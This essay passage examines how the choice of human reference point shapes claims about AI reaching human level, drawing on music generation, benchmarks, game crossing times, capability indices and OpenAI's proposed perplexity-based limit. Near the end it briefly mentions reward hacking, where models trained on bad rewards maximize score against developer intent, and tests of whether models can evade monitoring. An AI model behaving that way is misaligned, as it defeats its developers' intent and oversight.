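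Production quality generally makes comparison difficult, because people who hear a finished recording judge the composition and the production together. Cope released EMI's music on an album played by a computer-controlled piano, and the first three reviews were negative because the playing sounded stiff. He complained that the critics had mostly reviewed the performance rather than the compositions. Suno's production quality may instead give it an advantage over an independent artist with a cheap microphone.

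A newer system, *YuE2* (2026), separates the two skills by first writing a readable score with melody and chords, then turning it into audio. Expert listeners preferred its songs made with a score in 49.3 percent of comparisons and those made without one in 34.6 percent, with the rest tied, so better composing seems to improve the finished song. When the developers picked the best of eight attempts, experts preferred YuE2 to Suno v4.5 and were almost evenly divided between it and Suno v5. These comparisons rank the systems against each other but don't show where any of them would fall among human songwriters.

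Human music still does better on some measures. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *As AI-Generated Music Advances, Humans Still Lead in Creativity, CMU Research Finds*, listeners judged AI-assisted music less creative than tunes people composed without AI. The AI-assisted music was also slower and had fewer notes. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026) found that human-composed music was more effective at producing the intended calm or upbeat feeling in listeners. A generator can therefore score above a group of musicians on overall appeal but below them on creativity or emotional effect.

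### Songs on the charts

AI has now produced the top 40 hit that Synthtopia asked for. The AI-generated song "Walk My Walk", by Breaking Rust, reached No. 1 on Billboard's chart of country song downloads in late 2025, according to TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart*. In April 2026, an AI artist called IngaRose topped the global iTunes chart, according to Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026).

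In November 2026, an AI-generated rock ballad, "Did You Dream of Being an Adult?", spent three days at No. 1 on the Top 100 of Melon, a major South Korean music service. The Korea Daily's *'0 Copyright Fee' AI Track Claims #1 on Melon Chart* (2026) calls it the first song with fully AI-made composition and vocals to do so. It beat new releases by idol groups with large, organized fan bases. Two experienced ballad producers, working as MEOMURU, designed the lyrics and overall direction and used AI for the melody, arrangement and singing.

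Charts measure demand, which depends on more than the music. The Korean ballad spread as background music for short videos before it reached the charts. Hits are also the best of an enormous number of attempts. Suno alone generates 7 million songs a day, according to a company document obtained by Billboard and cited in Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026). At that rate it makes about 2.5 billion a year, so a few No. 1s are very weak evidence of how good a typical AI song is.

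Most AI-generated songs have hardly any audience. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that AI tracks make up about 44 percent of daily uploads to Deezer but less than 3 percent of streams, and that Deezer considers most of those streams fraudulent. The comparison is a little unfair to new music, because people also stream decades of older songs. Still, a song that can pass for human work may not attract any listeners.

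Charts may soon become less useful as evidence. In July 2026, major record labels called for a worldwide ban on AI songs in the charts (Tate, 2026, *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*). Hypebot's opinion piece *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) objects that the new rules identify generated recordings but ignore AI-assisted writing. If a person sings a tune that a machine wrote, the song counts as human. The human hits that researchers might compare with AI music will then be partly machine-made.

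### Three positions for one system

A system such as Suno is far above the median adult at turning a short brief into a finished pop song. It is also above the median independent artist on Jamendo if ordinary listeners judge the finished recordings.

The evidence comparing AI with professionals is thinner and depends on the genre. A ballad written and sung by AI beat professional releases in a country with a large and skilled pop industry. Current systems are arguably about level with working professionals at writing that kind of song, if a skilled person directs them and chooses among the results. This doesn't carry over to string quartets or film scores, because the chart doesn't measure those, and a generator that writes good ballads may be poor at composing fugues.

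Where AI music falls within the human range also depends on how much time the songwriter has. A generator finishes a song in seconds, and no songwriter could compete at that speed. Given a month, a good professional might well write a better song than the best of eight from the generator.

The system cannot be ranked against the greatest composers. A panel could rank its songs against new ones by fifty living songwriters who had the same brief, but Beethoven cannot write a new piece for such a test. Comparing a new imitation with one of his existing works tests whether the system can do what he had already shown to be possible.

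### Originality and context

Some critics would say that no better test could close this gap, because greatness in music depends on originality and context, which a blind test hides. Beethoven's symphonies were new when he wrote them, but a symphony in the same style would not be new today, however well made. Hofstadter also values music as a direct message from one soul to another, and he was horrified that a program which had never lived or suffered could imitate one. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* supports part of this objection. It warns that using the Turing test conflates being indistinguishable from human music with being artistically successful, and recommends the test mainly for checking whether music meets the basic standard of a particular style. By that measure, an original composer may even do worse than an imitator, because original music is less typical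 of its style.

Cope replied that all composers recombine what they have heard, knowingly or not, so originality is a matter of degree. In his book *Virtual Music*, he and Hofstadter debated whether EMI was creative. Cope is surely right that composers borrow constantly, but EMI usually borrowed from one composer at a time, so it could not have founded a new style. Today's generators learn from far more music (about 346,000 hours in YuE2's case) and could in principle combine it in ways that nobody has tried. Finding out whether other musicians want to build on the results would take years, as it does for human composers.

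The part of the objection about context is harder to connect with ability. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports that people responded less deeply to music with an AI label even when a person had composed it. The MIT Media Lab found that listeners were often more moved by a track when they believed, sometimes wrongly, that a person had written it. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) describes studies in which 88 percent of consumers said they preferred human-made music, yet within a minute of listening they rated the same AI song equally highly whether it was labeled as human or AI. They were still 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse AI music.

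Listeners reasonably care who made the music. But the same notes had a different effect under a different label, so the effect didn't measure how well the music was composed. If greatness requires a human life behind the music, no machine can be as great as Beethoven, and "as great as Beethoven" is no longer a level of composing ability that a forecaster could predict. The objection also applies only near the top of the range. Nobody expects a competent jingle writer to be original, so a machine can match one without being original.

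### Hearing music

Researchers usually test musical understanding on general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini, not on song generators. The musical part of Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI test did not compare the models with musicians. *The MUSE Benchmark* (Carone, Roman and Ripollés, 2025) gave ten listening tasks to four models and 200 people. Six of the people counted as expert musicians because their musical training put them in the top tenth of the Goldsmiths index's norms. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall.

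| Task | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All 200 people | Six musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the instrument | 25 | 98 | 90 | 98 |
| Identify a melody's shape | 25 | 97 | 70 | 95 |
| Notice an out-of-key note | 50 | 100 | 74 | 90 |
| Match two rhythms | 50 | 97 | 93 | 100 |
| Detect a shift in pitch | 50 | 81 | 93 | 100 |
| Tell major from minor chords | 50 | 58 | 67 | 83 |
| Match two chord sequences | 50 | 67 | 61 | 85 |
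| Notice a change of key | 50 | 88 | 65 | 92 |
| Pick the more off-beat rhythm | 50 | 69 | 60 | 92 |
| Count the beats in a group | 33 | 47 | 44 | 73 |

Gemini beat the average person on eight of the ten tasks. It was behind the musicians on seven, and far behind on most of those that require training. Beating the average person is not always impressive. At counting beats, for example, people scored only 11 points better than guessing. The musicians' scores come from about 60 answers per task, so small differences between their scores and Gemini's could be due to luck, but the 27-point gap in counting beats is very unlikely to be.

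Models have improved since then. *PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, 2026) has 250 multiple-choice questions about short passages from piano lessons on YouTube. Models received each passage either as sound or as a text listing every note. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 93.2 percent right from the text, and at least five of its 17 errors were due to faulty transcriptions or a wrong answer key. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best from sound, with 80.4 percent.

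That model also scored 63.6 percent without any music, by working out likely answers from the wording. When it heard the piano, it recovered only 46 percent of the points it would otherwise have lost, while Astra recovered 84 percent by reading the notes. So the strongest models can reason well about music once they know the notes, but have more trouble identifying the notes from audio. *PitchBench* (2026) cites another benchmark that also found leading models struggle more with audio than with written scores. Bradshaw and colleagues give no human results for comparison, so their results show progress but not how the models compare with pianists.

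### Reading scores

AI models can also have trouble reading written music. *OmniScore-Bench* (Dai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,000 questions about images of scores. On questions about visible facts, Astra scored 100 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99 percent. On questions that required working out the pitches of the notes, Astra scored 81.7 percent and Opus scored 56 percent.

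Astra always identified pitches correctly on clean computer-made scores, but only 57.2 percent of the time on scans of printed ones. Copying out a whole page was harder. On clean pages, Astra's errors amounted to 12.3 percent of the symbols in its copy and the original combined. On printed scans, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, had an error rate of 52.3 percent.

Most adults cannot read music, so even the weaker of these results is probably above the median adult. Professional copyists would presumably do better, since they could not keep their jobs if they got half a page wrong, but none took this test. In the closest human comparison, two experts with more than 20 years' experience each reviewed all the questions independently and agreed on 92.5 percent of them, and a third settled the rest.

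### Playing live with others

An accompanist has to play along with a melody without knowing where it will go, and can't go back and revise a bad bar as a composer can. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, trained a model to improvise chords under these conditions. It learned partly from a teacher model that was given the rest of the melody, and partly from rewards for chords that fit the melody in harmony and timing. In listening tests, it adapted well to melodies unlike those in its training data.

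Supplying chords is only a small part of what a band member does. *Real-Time Language Model Jamming* (2026) describes live use of such models as relatively limited and lists the weaknesses of earlier systems. BachDuet plays one note at a time on a strict rhythmic grid. RL-Duet responds instantly, but with coarse timing. Jam_Bot can improvise freely with a person, but its design depends on a particular artist's style.

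These systems can accompany a stranger's tune, which the median adult can't do. To place them among working musicians, researchers would need singers to perform the same songs with the systems and with pianists of known standing. Testing them live would also remove an advantage that song generators have in every other comparison, where someone can pick the best of several attempts.

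## How much the choice of reference point moves a forecast or a rule

Programs that improvise chords have passed the median adult, but they may still be months or decades away from matching a good session pianist. Kurzweil's third premise is that such gaps matter, because a forecast about one person's level can come true long before a forecast about another's. Their importance depends on the crossing time, which is how long AI takes to get from one level to the other. Researchers have estimated it for several tasks.

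### How long machines took in games and images

AI took the longest to cross the human range in chess, about 49 years. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program was playing at a beginner's level, about 800 Elo points, in 1957. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 was rated 2,902, above the best human rating, Garry Kasparov's 2,851. Slate Star Codex cited roughly the same number of years against the idea that AI would cross the range overnight.

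Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that crossing this range took AI more than 30 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives at least 33 years for draughts (checkers). Korzekwa (2020) estimates about 21 years for StarCraft, a video game of war and resource management. But AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives only three years for ImageNet, a test in which a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows.

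| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner's rating, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | Probably beginner level, about 1956 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Better than beginners, before 1987 | Better than the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beats someone who has just learned, 1998 | Beats a strong professional, 2018 | About 21 |
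| ImageNet | Median of five untrained people, 2012 | Better of two trained people, 2015 | 3 |

The starting dates are the weakest part of this table. The chess date comes from a graph in a 1999 book, whose sources AI Impacts could not find. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1,000 points in about 1950, which would put the start at least seven years earlier. For Go, the early levels are informed guesses from a programmer and a Go wiki, because the early programs mostly did not play in human tournaments and so had no ratings. The StarCraft date is based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs.

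The end dates are firmer, but they don't all mark the same place in the human range. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, beat a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's world championship circuit, so AI Impacts describes the end of that crossing as "high professional level", not superhuman. The result also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than human hands can. In chess, the crossing would last 40 years instead of 49 if we ended it when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

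In draughts, a forecast of when a program would be as good as the best player depended on one man, Marion Tinsley. He lost only five games between 1950 and 1992, according to *CHINOOK* (1996), a paper about the program that challenged him. In a 14-game exhibition match in 1990, Chinook lost one game to Tinsley and drew the other 13, which was the closest anyone had come to beating him in a match in over 40 years. In 1994 they drew six games before Tinsley withdrew with cancer, so the program won by default and never beat him in a completed match. Tinsley was far better than his nearest human rival, so Chinook had quite possibly passed every other player some years earlier.

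### Why images took three years

AI crossed the human range on ImageNet quickly partly because the two ends of that range are close together. For the lower end, AI Impacts staff and a few of their friends tried the task, and their five scores ran from 74 to 89 percent, with a median of 81. For the upper end, AI Impacts used the better of two people who had practiced on a few hundred images, with an error rate of 5.1 percent. Nobody labels ImageNet photographs competitively, so AI did not have to match a champion like Tinsley. In chess, thousands of people have spent their lives pushing up the top of the range.

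Even among those five people, the choice of reference point changes the answer. The winning program of 2012 got 15.3 percent wrong, and a program from 2015 got 4.5 percent. If we start from the best of the five, who got 11 percent wrong, the crossing began in 2013 at the earliest and lasted at most two years. If we start from the weakest, who got 26 percent wrong, it could have begun in 2011 and lasted four years.

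Image classifiers also crossed the human range quickly because they did so during a burst of progress, after AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition and its success led many other researchers to adopt neural networks. Chess programs took half a century to cross the human range in chess, as hardware and software slowly improved.

AI can take a long time to cross even a small part of the human range. Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. Automated systems started just below experts at this task and took around ten years to reach expert level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. That is three times as long as AI took on ImageNet, though the gap looks smaller.

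### Dating the levels in between

Chess ratings also let us estimate when programs passed players below champion level. From 1957 to 2006 the best program gained 2,102 points, or about 43 a year. If the gains had been steady, programs would have passed the average player, rated about 1,500, around 1973 and reached professional level, about 2,200, around 1990. Dividing the rating difference between two human levels by the points gained per year gives the number of years between those dates. Two people in 1957 who predicted the progress of computer chess perfectly would have given dates for human-level play more than 30 years apart if one meant the average player and the other meant the champion.

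Chess programs kept improving at much the same pace after they passed the champion. The best rating rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in 2020, about 47 points a year. So progress did not change speed at "human level", whichever human we choose as the reference.

Composing has no ratings, so any comparison is rough. Kurzweil's 1965 program already composed better than the median adult. Song generators reached about the level of working professionals around 2026, for one kind of pop ballad and with skilled people directing them. That gap of about 60 years is longer than the whole crossing of the human range took in chess. Imitating piano music and generating ballads are hardly the same skill, and few people were working on computer music for much of that time, but the gap is still evidence that the crossing isn't always quick.

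### From index points to people

Language models seem to have crossed much of the human range far more quickly, at least on exam questions. The best attempt to date this crossing uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The method comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, written with Google DeepMind researchers. It gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and finds the values that best fit the known scores. In its simplest form, the expected score is

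1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50 percent. This is the same kind of curve as the Elo formula, with the benchmark in the role of the opponent, and it has the same advantage. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that did.

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added people to this scale by sorting human scores from earlier studies into groups and treating each group as another model.

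| Group | Ability score | When the leading models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Close by early 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The forecast extends the recent trend in a straight line, and its 95 percent interval runs from May 2027 to March 2028. The dates imply a pace of about 0.8 points a year. A domain expert is 1.99 points below a top performer, so the choice between them as the reference point moves the date by about two and a half years. The gap between the average human and the top performer is 3.98 points, or about five years. That is a tenth of the crossing time in chess, but still a long time for anyone planning a career or writing a law.

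### How solid the human scores are

Most of the human groups have only two to four scores each. "Top performer" has two, one from the top player on a benchmark called GeoBench and one from a three-time gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, who got 90 percent on a set of competition problems. The skilled generalists' score on the same problems came from one computer science PhD student, who got 40 percent.

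A score of 90 percent also gives a poor estimate of a top performer's ability. On the S-shaped curve, going from 90 to 95 percent takes about as much extra ability as going from 50 to 68. A few lucky answers from one medalist can therefore move the estimated top of the human range by a lot, which also moves the forecast.

The groups are in the right order partly because the researchers removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks. These eight, mostly tests of common sense and simple puzzles, are easy for people and hard for AI. With them included, the average human ranked above the domain experts, because the method measures a test's difficulty by how much models struggle with it. Ordinary people had mostly taken tests that models find hard, while the experts had mostly taken science exams, and hardly anyone had taken both.

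A reader objected that the claims clearly couldn't be true, because average humans, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that passing the expert level means matching the accuracy of real experts on closed sets of technical questions, not being able to replace them. This is fair, but it makes "domain expert" a much narrower label than it sounds, since a conservatory professor's expertise is more than the ability to get 81 percent on a music theory quiz.

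### Checking the forecast

By November 2026 the forecast for top performers looked somewhat slow. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores about 150 on Epoch's published index, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace it should have been about 168 by November 2026, but Epoch scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, which is nearly half a year ahead. If we make the forecast earlier by the same amount, models reach the level of top performers in spring 2027 instead of October.

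Developers' unreleased models may be more capable than their released ones. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that an internal Anthropic model from November scores markedly higher than Fable 5.2.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's later work makes its single date less meaningful. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, written at the end of August 2026, replaces the one ability with four and puts the average human's puzzles back in. On scientific knowledge, models had already passed every human group. On long practical computer tasks, they were just reaching the skilled generalist and were forecast to reach a committee of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, they were level with the skilled generalist and were forecast to pass the top performers by mid-2028. The date for "top performer" therefore ranges from already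 past to mid-2028, depending on the skill.

This version shows its uncertainty more openly, and that uncertainty is large. Only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. In four of its ten runs, the calculation settled on a different answer, in which the best models were still below the average human on abstract puzzles. The researchers also had to assume that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist in every skill, which isn't always true of real people. A chemist, for example, may well be worse at puzzles than a clever lawyer.

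The labels on the human scores also changed between the two versions, though the scores did not. The olympiad medalist was called a top performer in March and a domain expert in August. A score of 89.8 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam, which the exam's creators had estimated, was attributed to domain experts in March and to top high-school students in August. Neither change is unreasonable.

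AI may also be improving at puzzles faster than assumed in the August forecast. By September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games.

### Telling the two kinds of disagreement apart

Suppose the best model has ability *c*, the threshold is *T*, and models gain *r* points a year. Someone who expects steady progress will predict that the threshold falls in

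(T − c) / r

years. Two forecasters who differ over *r* disagree about AI. If they differ only over *T*, they disagree about what to call human level.

Disagreements about the reference point are easy to confuse with disagreements about the pace of progress. GPT-5 had an ability of 2.81 on the policy lab's first scale. An optimist who expected 0.8 points a year and took human level to mean the top performer would have predicted it in a little over two years. A skeptic who expected half that pace but meant a committee of experts would have predicted it in about five months. The skeptic would have given the earlier date despite expecting slower progress. If both had meant the top performer, the skeptic would have predicted a wait of more than four years.

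Well-known forecasts differ in their thresholds at least this much. The AI Impacts surveys ask AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition includes cost as well as ability, so a machine that composed better than any film composer would not qualify if it cost more to run than the composer's fee. Because the definition also requires every task, the date depends on the last task machines master, and one occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for decades.

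The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a different milestone, an AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Unlike most definitions of AGI, this milestone specifies both the population and the percentile. Assuming AI reaches it this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. Both groups used the same threshold, so the three-year difference comes from their views about AI.

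The 20-odd years between those dates and the policy lab's 2027 are harder to interpret. Some of the gap must come from the different thresholds, because answering technical questions as well as a top performer requires much less than doing every desk job as well as a very good professional. Some may come from different views about the pace of AI. We can't tell how much each contributes without asking the same people about both milestones.

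Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) found that 91 percent of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they have about the same *c* in the formula and probably differ over *r*. They may also differ over *T*, since a researcher and a member of the public can have quite different ideas of what wins a Nobel Prize.

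A Nobel-level discovery is far above the 90th percentile of scientists, yet it could easily come first, because it takes only one success in one field. In music, a machine might write one great symphony but be unable to run a rehearsal, teach a class or negotiate a contract. It would be near the top of the human range in composition but fall short of the institute's milestone in many other skills. So a threshold based on a more impressive human isn't necessarily harder for a machine to reach.

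Surveys could separate the two kinds of disagreement fairly easily by asking each person about several thresholds, such as the median, the 90th percentile and the best in the same occupation. Differences between one person's answers would show the effect of the threshold, and differences between people on the same threshold would show how much they disagree about AI.

### When money depends on the definition

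A vague definition of AGI can do more harm in a contract than in a forecast, because the parties can end up in court over it. Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI have tied some of Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI has reached AGI. OpenAI's charter would be a poor basis for such a clause, because it doesn't specify whether AGI must outperform the median worker or the best one. Based on the policy lab's numbers, that choice could move the date AGI is reached by several years, and the two companies would have opposite interests in which standard is used.

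The $100 billion profit test that the companies reportedly considered avoids this problem, since accountants can check it. But a company could build a machine that is better than everybody and still fail the test because it sells the machine at a low price.

### A limit on AI "relative to people"

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a rule that depends on human ability even more directly. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety grow. Society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

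To measure this, OpenAI proposes *perplexity*, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* on each token is −ln(p), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 50 percent, and 2.3 if it gave 10 percent. The average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction. Researchers measure it after *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and before later training teaches it to solve problems and be helpful.

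Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's models. The last column below converts each figure into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major new mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
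| Where he expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

On this scale, ten percentage points separate fluent conversation from groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki warns that as models approach the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows, smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Because the same change in perplexity can mean different changes in ability, a limit set slightly too low or too high could be far off in terms of ability. Pachocki hasn't proposed a first limit or a starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

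### Where people would fall on the perplexity scale

Pachocki measured perplexity on OpenAI's internal code. A limit relative to people needs a human score, but he doesn't list the lack of one among the measure's weaknesses. Getting one would be awkward, because the score would depend on the choice of reference population as much as it does for composing. Most adults can't program, so the median adult would do very badly, and the best human at the task would probably be the engineer who wrote the file.

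Even a good programmer might do badly at this test, because she would have to state a probability for each possible next token, thousands of times over. Suppose she gives the right token 50 percent half of the time and 10 percent the other half. Her average loss is 1.5, much worse than GPT-3.5's, though she may write far better software. If she is ever completely certain and wrong, her loss is infinite. The test rewards assigning accurate probabilities to small details, and people don't need that skill to write a program, just as a composer doesn't need to guess the next note in somebody else's sonata.

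A model could be superhuman at prediction and still be worse than most professionals at everything we care about. GPT-3.5 may well have been one. Measuring prediction can show that one model is ahead of another, but not how far either is ahead of people until somebody connects the measure to tasks that people do.

OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of "model IQ", according to NDTV Profit. But perplexity, unlike an IQ score, doesn't involve comparison with a reference population. A limit based on perplexity also wouldn't rise or fall with human capabilities, as Altman wants the limits to do, unless someone measured those capabilities separately and adjusted it.

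### Kaplan's objections

Large changes in ability can also leave perplexity almost unchanged. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although they came almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. On the policy lab's index, leading models passed both the skilled generalist and the domain expert during those years, but a limit based on perplexity alone would hardly have detected either change.

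Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in December and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on *reinforcement learning*, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code by rewarding good results.

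He compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart, which is more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable by 12 points. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.

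Pachocki concedes much of this. He acknowledges in his essay that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, and he wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". How developers would respond to such a limit is a harder problem. IT之家 reports Kaplan's warning that they could game the measure, and that restricting only pretraining might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can train a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers want, so the rule could lead developers to reach the same ability in a riskier way.

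Comparing companies is also difficult because they split text into different tokens and use different test sets. According to thezvi, Microsoft could report a directly comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. This problem is probably solvable. Microsoft's AI chief suggested measuring loss per byte instead of per token, and companies could agree on a shared test set.

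Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks run after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to help build the next one.

Two of these measures specify the relevant people much more precisely than "relative to people" does. A test of evasion compares the model with the particular staff and software monitoring it. An estimate of research speed compares it with working AI researchers, who are much more like the hundred engineers in Kurzweil's thought experiment than the hundred shoppers. A model could fall short of the median adult at many everyday tasks and still be dangerous by either measure, and a regulator who waited for it to become human-level at everything would act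 too late.
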